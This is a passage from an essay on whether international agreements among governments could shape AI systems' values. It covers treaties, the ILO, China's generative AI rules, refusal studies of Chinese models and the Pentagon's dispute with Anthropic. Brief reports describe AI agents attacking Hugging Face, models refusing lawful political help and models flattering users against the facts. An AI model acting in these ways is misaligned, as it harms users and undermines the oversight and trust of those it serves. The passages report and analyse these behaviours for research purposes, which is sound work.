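The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Most of the governments that gave up mines had little use for them, so the ban is weaker evidence of self-restraint than the number of members suggests. Finland is an exception. It has a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia and had planned to defend it partly with mines, but it joined the treaty in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines.

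Finland has since left, along with Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. All five gave notice in 2025, and their withdrawals had taken effect by late February 2026. The treaty lets a member leave six months after giving notice, but a member at war when the six months end must wait until the war is over. Ukraine, which was at war, told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty doesn't provide for suspension.

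The governments that withdrew and most of their voters seem to have changed their minds for the same reason. The withdrawals partly support the view that governments accept limits only until they need the weapon, but they don't show that these governments were acting against their people. Finland's parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave. People who live near the Russian border would suffer first in an invasion, though they would also live beside the mines afterwards.

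A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated outside the convention could follow the same course. A hundred governments could probably agree on a fairly strict text if Russia and the United States weren't there to dilute it. But armies will find it harder to give up autonomous drones than mines, because drones have made tanks and helicopters largely obsolete on the Ukrainian front, according to a New York Times report that Deen cites. Poland and Finland might not sign.

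### A court that can try presidents

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Being a head of government is no defence. Few rules seem less attractive to office-holders as a class, yet governments adopted the court's statute in Rome on 17 July 1998 by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. Individual countries' votes were not recorded, but the United States, China and Israel said afterwards that they had voted against.

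Negotiators had hoped for consensus, but on the last night India and the United States proposed amendments. Norway moved that the conference take no action on them, and large majorities agreed. Under a consensus rule, either government could have held up the statute, as Russia later held up the word "negotiate".

Some governments probably voted yes because they never expected one of their own ministers to be tried. The court can act only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to prosecute, so a country with honest courts runs little risk. Political scientists disagree about whether governments at greater risk joined too. Beth Simmons and Allison Danner reported in 2010 that countries with weak legal systems and a recent civil war were among those likely to join. They think such governments wanted to make a believable promise to stop committing atrocities. Terrence Chapman and Stephen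 Chaudoin reported in 2013 that non-democracies with weak legal systems and a history of civil violence were among the least likely to join. The findings depend largely on how researchers measure the risk and which years they count.

The International Criminal Court has no police, so it relies on governments to arrest people. Its judges issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in March 2023, but Mongolia, a member of the court, hosted him the following year without arresting him. In March 2025, the Philippine government sent a former president, Rodrigo Duterte, to The Hague to face charges over killings in his war on drugs. He had withdrawn the country from the court in 2019, but the court kept its jurisdiction over crimes committed before then. By the time of his arrest, Duterte's family and his successor's, once allies, had become bitter rivals. Office-holders may share an interest in immunity,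 but a politician who has lost power can't count on his successor to respect it.

### Why governments join human rights treaties

A weapons treaty gives a government something in return, because other governments promise to disarm too. A human rights treaty gives it much less, since a minister in Rome gains little when Denmark promises not to jail its critics. Moravcsik, who argued that executive cartels help ministers escape control at home, asked in *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000) why governments would accept a treaty that increases that control.

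His answer is that they want to bind their successors. Suppose an elected party thinks a binding court would be worth 10 to it if a dictator later tried to take power, because judges abroad could expose his abuses early and encourage resistance. While the country is democratic, the court costs the party 2 by overruling some of its laws. The party should support the court if

chance of a dictatorship × 10 > 2

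A new democracy with a 30 per cent chance of collapse gains 3 and joins, while an old democracy with a 2 per cent chance gains only 0.2 and refuses. A dictator also refuses, because the court would threaten him from the first day.

Moravcsik tested this on the negotiations of 1949 and 1950 that produced the European Convention on Human Rights. Newer democracies such as Italy, West Germany and Austria supported a compulsory court to which individuals could complain. Britain, the Netherlands and the Scandinavian monarchies opposed it, as did the less democratic governments of Greece and Turkey. This counts against the view that governments sought human rights treaties mainly from idealism or to impose their values on others, because the oldest and most powerful democracies should then have led. He had only about fifteen governments to compare, and several of the new democracies had just lived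 under fascism or occupation, which gave them a reason for idealism as well as for insurance. But idealism doesn't easily explain Britain's opposition.

The negotiators compromised by making the strongest parts optional. Britain did not let individuals take complaints to Strasbourg, where the court sits, until 1966, and France did not until 1981. From 1998 every member had to accept the court's jurisdiction and the right of individuals to complain. By then joining the convention had become a practical condition of entry to the European Union, which many governments wanted for other reasons.

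The court has since decided a case much like the anonymous writer's. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found photographs of him online and apparently used facial recognition to identify him and then locate him on the metro. A Russian court fined him for failing to notify the authorities of a one-person demonstration. In 2023 the judges in Strasbourg ruled unanimously that Russia had violated his privacy and his freedom of expression. But the Council of Europe had expelled Russia the year before, after the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia no longer carried out the Strasbourg court's judgments.

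The court has been more lenient about surveillance in general. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), it found that Britain's bulk interception of communications had lacked adequate safeguards, such as independent approval at the start, but accepted that governments may intercept in bulk. The required safeguards do limit governments, but leave them with most of the power they wanted.

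### What the treaties change

A government gives up no power by signing a treaty it can ignore. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared 166 countries over nearly forty years. She asked whether countries that had ratified treaties on five subjects, including torture, genocide and fair trials, behaved better than similar countries that hadn't. They generally didn't, and some behaved worse than their wealth and type of government would predict. She suggests that ratifying a treaty may relieve outside pressure on a government to change.

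Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui (2005) studied 153 countries from 1976 to 1999. They found that governments that had joined more human rights treaties weren't less repressive and were sometimes more so. But countries whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations tended to have better human rights records.

James Vreeland (2008) found that dictatorships that allow several political parties practise more torture than those that allow none, but are also more likely to join the UN's convention against torture. He thinks the parties explain both. Dictators have little need to torture opponents who are too frightened to organise. Where parties can organise, dictators torture more, but the parties can also press them for concessions, and signing the convention is one of the easiest to make.

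Governments that plan to behave well may also be more likely to join, which would make treaties look more effective than they are. Simmons tried to allow for this in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She compared countries over several decades, using factors such as how many neighbours had joined to separate a treaty's effect from a government's own intentions. Treaties changed little in stable democracies, which mostly protected the rights already, or in stable dictatorships, where nobody could use them. They helped most in countries between the two, such as those that had recently begun holding elections. She argues that a treaty puts a subject on the national agenda, gives lawyers something to cite in court, and encourages people to organise because they think they might win. Neighbours' decisions may also affect a country in other ways, so her method doesn't fully remove the problem.

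The records may also mislead. Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that organisations such as Amnesty International have become better at finding abuses and stricter in judging them. If a country has 100 cases of torture in one year and monitors find 60 per cent of them, they record 60. If it has 80 cases thirty years later and they find 90 per cent, they record 72, although torture has fallen by a fifth. If the country joined a treaty in between, the treaty will seem to have made things worse. When Fariss corrected for this, joining the convention against torture was associated with better behaviour, though that doesn't show that the treaty caused it.

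Augusto Pinochet's military government in Chile joined the convention against torture in 1988, presumably expecting it to have little effect. Ten years later British police arrested Pinochet in London on a Spanish warrant. Britain's highest court held that he could face extradition for torture committed after 8 December 1988, because by then Chile, Spain and Britain had all joined the convention. The British government sent him home on grounds of ill health, but Chilean judges had become bolder and began to investigate him.

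Human rights treaties seem to work mainly through people who don't govern, such as lawyers, judges and campaigners. A government can give up little when it signs a treaty and later lose control of how others use it. This counts against premise 4, because the limit may become stronger than the governments intended. But it doesn't help the people who need help most, those in countries where the government controls the courts and has closed the campaign groups.

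### UNESCO and mass surveillance

In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence by acclamation. Its section on proportionality says AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". China, Russia and Saudi Arabia were members at the time, but the United States had left at the end of 2018.

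Selfish governments rejected a prohibition on mass surveillance in the bargaining example, so this sentence seems to count against premise 4. Supporters of the premise can reply that the recommendation isn't binding. Members have to report periodically on what they've done about it, but UNESCO can't penalise them, and no court will hear a complaint that a government ignored the sentence. The text also doesn't define mass surveillance, so an interior ministry can put facial recognition cameras in every station and say that it is looking only for suspects.

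Governments gave up very little by agreeing to the sentence, and opposing it would have been embarrassing. This would explain how they could agree on it while several were expanding surveillance at home. They have been more careful with binding rules. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some kinds of social scoring and most live facial recognition by police in public places, but it lets police use live facial recognition to search for suspects in serious crimes and for missing people, and it doesn't apply to systems used only for national security.

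The UNESCO text still has some value. Twenty-four experts wrote the first draft, and government officials could have removed a sentence like this during negotiations if they had been determined to. A campaigner in Brazil or India can now point out that her own government agreed to it. If Simmons is right about human rights treaties, that might help a little in a country with a free press and independent judges. But the text isn't legally binding, so it is much less useful to her lawyer than a treaty would be.

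### Votes for workers and employers

One way to stop governments from keeping only the interests they share is to give votes to people who don't govern. The International Labour Organization (ILO) has done this since 1919. Each of its 187 member states sends four delegates to its yearly conference: two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. Each delegate votes separately, and a new convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast.

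If every delegate voted, governments would have 374 of the 748 votes, employers 187 and workers 187. A convention would need 499 votes to pass.

| How workers and employers vote | Government votes needed, out of 374 |
|---|---|
| Both groups in favour | 125 (33%) |
| One group in favour, the other against | 312 (83%) |
| Both groups against | The convention can't pass |
| Only governments have votes | 250 (67%) |

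Workers and employers together can therefore pass a convention that two-thirds of government delegates oppose, or block one that every government wants. When they disagree, a convention needs support from more governments than it would in an ordinary body with a two-thirds rule. In practice, fewer votes are cast because many delegates abstain or stay away.

In 1996 most employers' delegates to the International Labour Organization refused to support a convention on people who do paid work at home, such as seamstresses. It passed by 246 votes to 14, with 152 abstentions, because workers' delegates and enough governments supported it. Fewer than 20 countries have ratified it. Non-governmental delegates can change what an international body adopts, but governments still decide whether to be bound by it. China, India, Brazil and the United States haven't ratified even the organization's 1948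 convention on the freedom to form trade unions.

Non-governmental delegates may do more good by starting proceedings than by voting. In December 1981 Poland's military government imposed martial law and suspended Solidarity, an independent trade union with about ten million members. At the ILO's next conference, workers' delegates from France and Norway filed a complaint against Poland. The ILO set up a commission of inquiry, which found that Poland had violated the freedom to form unions. Poland gave notice that it would leave the organisation, but later withdrew the notice. Western governments could also have complained, but the workers' delegates could do so without first persuading a foreign ministry.

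Governments gave workers these seats under pressure. In 1919 strikes were spreading through Europe, and the Russian Revolution was less than two years old. Many governments preferred international labour standards to the risk of a revolution. The workers also had unions that could choose a delegate and call a strike if nobody listened.

In a body for AI similar to the International Labour Organization (ILO), seats for outsiders would weaken governments' shared bias only if the outsiders didn't share it. Governments formally nominate the ILO's workers' delegates, in agreement with the country's main unions, so a country that allows only one official union sends a delegate who is unlikely to oppose the government. AI companies would presumably take the employers' seats. Some sell to police forces, and a company that wants contracts in many countries has reason not to annoy interior ministers.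 Anonymous critics have no union, and it isn't obvious who could vote on their behalf.

An independent staff offers a different kind of protection. *Back to Basics*, by Daugirdas and Linos, describes how the Financial Action Task Force, whose rules on charities gave some governments a way to restrict their critics, began as an informal club and later acquired a permanent secretariat. When its executive secretary, David Lewis, resigned in 2021, he argued that a strong and impartial secretariat was the best protection against domination by individual states. His argument is plausible for a small country facing a large one, but a secretariat is less help to citizens when the member governments all want the same thing, because those governments still choose the policy and pay the staff.

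### The UN's scientific panel

The 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cannot vote on government decisions. They serve in a personal capacity, so no foreign ministry may instruct them. The UN Secretary-General chose the candidates from more than 2,600 applicants, and no more than two could share a nationality or an employer. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

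Governments approve the main summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, so each can try to soften findings it dislikes. The AI panel's mandate doesn't require this approval, so its members can publish conclusions that diplomats would not have accepted. But they are not allowed to tell governments what to do or to cover military uses of AI.

The panel can at least give governments facts. As the General Assembly opened in September 2026, the panel published a brief on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France had called the meeting, and newspapers had covered the attack for weeks, so the brief may have made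 little difference. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said there that governments' talks about AI must not turn into global governance of it.

That brief criticised a company's systems, which few governments have a reason to defend. A brief on how police forces use AI to identify critics would be a much harder test of the panel's independence. The panel's members could probably agree on the facts, but they serve three-year terms, and anyone who wanted another term would need the approval of the governments the brief described.

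## How an agreement among governments could reach an AI system's values

Premise 5 is that what bodies of governments agree on would reach AI systems. Only developers can change what a model does, so an agreement would have to work through them. Developers first train a language model to predict a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and then use examples and ratings to train it to give the answers they want. They can also add filters and standing instructions before they release it. Governments can influence these stages by at least five routes.

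| Route | Who acts | What changes in the AI system | Reach today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour documents | A developer writes rules and trains a model on them | What it tends to do for every user | International, but voluntary |
| Legal duties before release | A regulator sets tests, and developers train models to pass them | Training data, refusals and filters | National, plus the European Union |
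| Purchasing terms | A ministry sets conditions for its suppliers | Permitted uses, and perhaps a special version | Almost entirely national |
| State-influenced text | State media publish, censors delete, and developers collect what remains | The facts and opinions it has learned | International, without any agreement |
| Licensing or testing by an international agency | An agency examines models, and governments block those that fail | Whatever a developer must change to pass | None |

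Most of the evidence on these routes comes from governments acting alone.

### Documents that developers train on

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described in 2022 how a model can learn from written principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against one of the principles and rewrites it. The company trains the model on the rewritten answers, then trains it to prefer the one of two answers that better fits a principle. Suppose a principle were "assist competent authorities acting under national law". A model that at first declined the police officer's request would criticise its refusal, because the officer is a competent authority, and write an answer that named the anonymous writer. After training on many such examples, it would name her even if nobody showed it the principle.

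A text agreed among governments has already reached a model in this way. Some of the principles Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. One of these principles was to choose the answer that most supports freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood. This is good evidence for premise 5, but it supports the argument as a whole poorly because the declaration protects people from their governments. No government asked Anthropic to use the declaration, and the company could have ignored it, just as any developer may ignore UNESCO's sentence against mass surveillance.

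Anthropic replaced these principles in January 2026 with a longer document, which instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately, including Anthropic. OpenAI's equivalent document says that nobody should use its models for mass surveillance. Both companies can rewrite these documents at any time. A treaty specifying what developers must put in them would affect models very directly, but no such treaty exists.

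### China's rules for generative AI

The legal route is easiest to follow in China, where the government issued rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) in July 2023. Article 4, as translated in Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires services to uphold "core socialist values", an official list that includes patriotism, freedom and the rule of law. The article also forbids inciting people to subvert state power and, according to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), inciting separatism or harming the nation's image.

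In China, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before releasing a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Pan and Xu report that 238 services completed the registration in 2024. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, also audits how models answer politically sensitive questions.

Since 1 November 2025, China's national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) has set tests for these general duties. The main tests cover a model's development from data collection to release.

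| Stage | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Sample each source, and reject it if more than 5 per cent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy" |
| Preparing data | Filter all of it with keywords, software or human checks |
| Training | Make the safety of answers a main measure of quality, for example by training on a bank of risky questions and testing again after each update |
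| Answers | Ensure that at least 90 per cent of sampled answers contain none of 31 types of risk |
| Refusals | Refuse obviously extreme questions and those that obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others |

The rule on sources can remove much more than the forbidden text. A source may be a whole web domain, so if 6 of 100 articles sampled from a foreign newspaper are forbidden, the rule can exclude the whole newspaper, including the other 94 articles.

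The 31 risks include many that people everywhere would want a developer to avoid. The standard builds on official guidance from February 2024, which listed discrimination and breaches of privacy alongside subversion and separatism. A developer that trains a model to pass therefore teaches it to protect both users and the state, and the overall pass rate doesn't show which it learned better.

A developer can't easily pass the test by making its model refuse every political question. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, developers must keep one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. Testers draw 300 questions from each bank, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first sample and no more than 5 per cent of the second. Under the 2024 guidance, which had the same thresholds, the questions to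 be answered were supposed to include some on China's political system and history.

Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The American research centre that translated it questions how far officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely to release new models.

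These rules apply only to services for the public in China. They can still affect users elsewhere if a company trains refusals into a model to comply with them and then publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download.

### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four from China and five from the United States. The questions covered protests, dissidents and other subjects that the government had censored. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations, because a model can answer the same question differently. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. None of the American models refused more than 3 per cent of the time.

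Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

Chinese models might refuse more because they learned from Chinese text, which is already censored. As *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* explains, a developer's region affects the training data, the supported languages and the moderation rules, and outsiders have difficulty separating these influences. Pan and Xu tested the training-text explanation by asking the same questions in English. The language made some difference, but much less than the country of origin did. The gap between Chinese and American models was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive subjects, so the Chinese models weren't just worse at answering. ChatGLM, which refused least, was released before the 2023 rules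 took effect, but it also came from a university laboratory, which may be why it refused less. The study doesn't prove that the rules caused the refusals.

Liu, Yu and colleagues designed a more precise test in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026). They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in a fictional place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Four models from Chinese companies and four from American ones answered 72 requests for each setting, in English.

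| Developers | Refused when set in China | In a foreign democracy | In a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

For example, the Chinese model Kimi gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the city to one in China, it declined to give the same help and pointed the user to official channels.

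Half of the requests were for help organising other people, and half were only for help expressing an opinion. The Chinese models refused 59.7 per cent of the first kind and 32.6 per cent of the second. They even refused 53.7 per cent of requests to organise people in support of the government. This fits earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that censors tolerate much criticism but remove posts that could lead to street protests.

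When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between China and a foreign democracy shrank from about 62 percentage points to about 20, partly because the models more often avoided the request without openly refusing it. They did this in 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English. Liu and colleagues don't claim that regulation caused any of this.

The American models' refusal rate of 22.9 per cent is a reason not to read every refusal as loyalty to a state. A model might decline to plan a march in Beijing because the police could arrest the user. To tell caution from loyalty, we would have to see whether the model explained the danger and offered something safer, or just told the user to trust the authorities.

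### State media in training data

Governments can also influence models without talking to developers, by publishing a lot of free text. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched two large public collections of training text and found 118 million pages from state media. They counted any outlet that a government owns, funds or strongly influences as state media, so the total includes the BBC as well as Russia's RT.

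State media made up only 0.19 per cent of the English pages collected in 2025, down from 0.36 per cent in 2013. But the share of those state media pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 to 93 per cent. These figures apply each outlet's 2025 classification to every year. With the 2022 classification, the share rose from 33 to 82 per cent. Much of the recent rise happened because independent outlets blocked the programs that collect web pages, while controlled outlets mostly didn't. So when a public broadcaster blocks these programs because it wants payment for its journalism, a larger share of the state media pages collected comes from government-controlled outlets that give theirs away.

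State media matter much more in languages with little text online. They supplied 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur text and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian. Controlled outlets produced nearly 60 per cent of the state media pages in each language, so they supplied roughly a tenth of all the Uyghur text. A high share isn't always a worry, since independent public broadcasters supplied 7.7 per cent of the text in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian.

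This text can change what a model says. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Waight and colleagues (2026), in which further training on media coordinated by the Chinese state made models more favourable to the Chinese government. In their own experiment, Li and colleagues asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and let the models look up articles before answering. Articles from a country's state media moved the answers towards that country's claims. Its English-language articles, written mainly for foreigners, had the strongest effect. The models tested were fairly old, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

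A developer can filter such text out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed Russian state propaganda from its training data, citing a Latvian regulator that had restricted access to Russian state media websites. They also filtered ordinary Russian pages by topic, because Russian law silences one side of some debates, such as those on gay rights. A model trained on what remains online could treat the official view as the common one. So censorship can affect a foreign model even if its training data contains no state media, and one government's list of restricted websites can help a developer remove another government's propaganda.

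Each government wants models to absorb its own account, and these accounts contradict one another. Governments therefore pursue this interest in parallel and don't need an agreement to do so.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also set conditions on what it buys. In July 2025 Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The same month, the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

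Anthropic's terms prohibited using its AI for mass surveillance of people inside the United States or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. In late February he gave Anthropic a few days to agree.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a statement on 26 February. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and he supported the use of AI for foreign intelligence. But he said that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. On surveillance, he pointed out that agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine these records into a picture of any person's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore not prevent this kind of surveillance.

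The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and would not let any company dictate its operational decisions.

On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", which would keep it out of defence work. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Defense Department the same day and said it had kept similar limits on surveillance and weapons. Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that officials had probably punished the company for criticising them in public. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend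 a separate designation and scheduled a hearing for May. Anthropic was then barred from Defense Department contracts but could work with other agencies while the two cases continued.

The phrase "any lawful use", like the invented committee's "authorities acting under national law", leaves the government's own law as the only limit. The department had a serious argument, since voters can remove a president but never chose Amodei, and an army can't easily plan around a supplier that may object to an operation. But the department was asking for more than the right to direct its own soldiers, because a supplier that accepts the phrase can no longer refuse uses that Congress hasn't yet thought to prohibit.

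The dispute was about a contract, but a model that has learned to refuse surveillance work will still refuse it when a contract allows it, so the buyer needs a version with different training. In 2025 Anthropic announced that it had made models for national security customers that refuse less often when they handle classified material. The versions that the public uses don't have to change, which limits how many AI systems a government could influence this way.

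Governments rarely buy jointly, but in 2025 NATO, whose 32 member governments decide by consensus, bought an AI system for military planning from the American company Palantir. If allied governments all wrote "any lawful use" into their contracts, a company that refused the term would lose many customers instead of one, and fewer companies could afford to refuse.

### An international testing agency

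The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, is the usual template for an international AI agency. Governments would agree on a treaty that listed the dangers to test for. The agency would then write the tests and examine each new model, and member governments would ban failing models from their markets or deny the developers advanced chips. A developer that wanted customers in those countries would retrain its model until it passed.

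No agreement among governments currently determines an AI system's values. The UN's Global Dialogue can't order anyone to change a model. Several governments have institutes that test advanced models, and some of these institutes have run tests together, but they can't jointly stop a release.

Such an agency could begin with tests that nearly everyone would support, such as whether a model helps people make a virus. The risk comes from how governments could add more tests. China's standard sets a single pass rate for 31 types of risk, and an official can add another type just by amending an appendix. If members of an international agency could add tests by majority vote, a coalition could add one for "extremism" alongside the one for bioweapons. Requiring consensus for each new test would make this much harder, so in this case governments' vetoes would protect people.

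### Three requests under two rules

We can't directly observe whether a model's values are state-centric or human-centric, but we can vary the details of a request and see which ones change its response. Suppose a ministry wants to know who leaked a memo. Testers could send the request 100 times from an official with a judge's order and 100 times from an official without one. If the model helps 92 times with the order and 90 times without it, it is responding almost entirely to the official's position, and the rule is state-centric. If it helps 70 times with the order and 10 times without it, the model is putting a condition on the state's power.

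| Request | State-centric answer | Human-centric answer | Where the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official uploads a leaked memo and emails from 40 employees, and asks who the leaker is | Compares the writing styles and gives a name | Asks what the memo reveals and whether a court has approved the search, and refuses if the memo exposes wrongdoing | Both help a court-supervised search for someone who published the addresses of protected witnesses |
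| A user asks for a leaflet, a permit application and a rota of stewards for a lawful march | Refuses, or suggests writing to the authorities, even if the march supports the government | Helps, and warns the user if the police may arrest marchers anyway | Both refuse to help anyone bring petrol bombs |
| A student asks why some people want their region to become independent | Gives only the government's view, or declines to discuss it | Explains the arguments of both sides and what the law says | Both say who controls the region now, and refuse to plan an attack |

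The rules produce the same response to most ordinary requests from police officers and students. They differ when a person needs something her government would rather she didn't have, so a test that used only ordinary requests would miss the difference.

"State-centric" is also ambiguous, because a model may protect every state or only the one where its developers live. The Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' experiment mostly did the second, since they refused only 24 per cent of requests about a foreign democracy. If governments shared an interest in preventing protest and had jointly written it into models, we should expect high refusal rates whatever the country.

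### What rival governments could agree on

Chinese practice shows what one government wants at home, but not what it could persuade others to adopt. The three requests would probably fare differently in a negotiation.

Governments' interests overlap most in the case of the leaker. Elected and unelected ministers both dislike leaks, and the cybercrime convention suggests that governments can agree on powers to obtain data. They could quite plausibly agree on a joint rule that AI systems should help authorised investigators. Elected governments might insist on a judge's approval, but the final text could leave that requirement to national law.

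Governments could exchange favours on protest, as North and South did with exiles. China could offer to train its models not to help organise marches in Paris if French models stopped helping to organise them in Shanghai. France would gain little from this, because lawful marches don't threaten its form of government, and its ministers may need to march themselves if they lose the next election. A group of autocracies might make such a bargain, but a universal body almost certainly couldn't.

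Secession is harder still, because governments want opposite answers. Ukraine wants models to say that Crimea is Ukrainian, and Russia wants them to say that it is Russian. The two might compromise by having models decline to say whose territory it is, or by having them follow local law and give one answer in Kyiv and another in Moscow.

Developers would accept an order to omit something more readily than an order to say something false. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) want lawfulness to be one of a few fixed limits on AI behaviour, but they distinguish laws that require omission from laws that require false statements. European law already makes search engines omit some results about a person at that person's request, and Kazeev and Phan don't expect AI companies to leave Europe over such rules. They think a model should disclose omissions where the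 law allows. When a government demands a false statement, a model can often decline to discuss the subject. If that is also illegal, the developer must obey or leave the market.

Li and colleagues' experiment offers little support for the hope that mixing every government's account would cancel out the bias. When their models could look up articles from the state media of all the countries that claimed a territory, their answers became more consistent across languages but agreed with Wikipedia even less than when each model read one country's media. Wikipedia isn't always right, but a compromise among governments' accounts can be stable without being accurate.

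Companies already have to obey the law where they operate, so the effect of a joint text on deference to local law depends on whether it permits models to follow that law or requires them to. At present a company can stay out of a country whose demands it dislikes, as OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed out of China, and people there sometimes reach its models anyway. If governments promised to enforce one another's content rules, a court in California could order a company to stop explaining a secession claim to users in another country. This would make the model state-centric even if the governments had not agreed on any political opinion.

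### If companies choose instead

If governments don't decide how AI systems treat anonymous writers, marchers and students, companies will. LaCroix distinguishes the people an AI system acts for, such as its developer and users, from the people it affects. The anonymous writer is only in the second group. She didn't train the model the officer uses, doesn't pay for it, and may never learn that it exists.

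Companies compete, as governments do, but they also share interests. They all want access to large markets, so they have a reason not to offend the governments that control them. Most want to collect data about their users. They also want users to come back, and Kazeev and Phan describe how models trained on people's approval learn to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Even a company that accepts a large loss to protect people may protect only some of them. Amodei's objection concerned the surveillance of Americans, who are a small share of humanity.

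Competition among companies might still protect people if they could choose a better supplier, but in the writer's case the police choose. On the earlier scale, 0 is best for humanity and 10 lets the police do much as they like. Suppose companies lean towards the police by only 1 point, half as much as governments do, and differ from one another as widely as governments do. If five companies make good enough models, their average position is about 1. But the police need only one supplier, and the most permissive of the five will be at about 6.8 on average. If governments adopted a rule by majority vote and enforced it on all five, the rule would be at about 2. If a veto blocked it, the police would keep their supplier at 6.8.

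The same competition helps the marcher and the student. Each chooses her own model, so if four companies refuse to draft the leaflet or explain the secession claim, she can use the fifth. The writer and the leaker therefore have the most to gain from a good joint rule. A bad one would hurt the marcher and the student most, because a rule that bound every company would leave them no other model to turn to.
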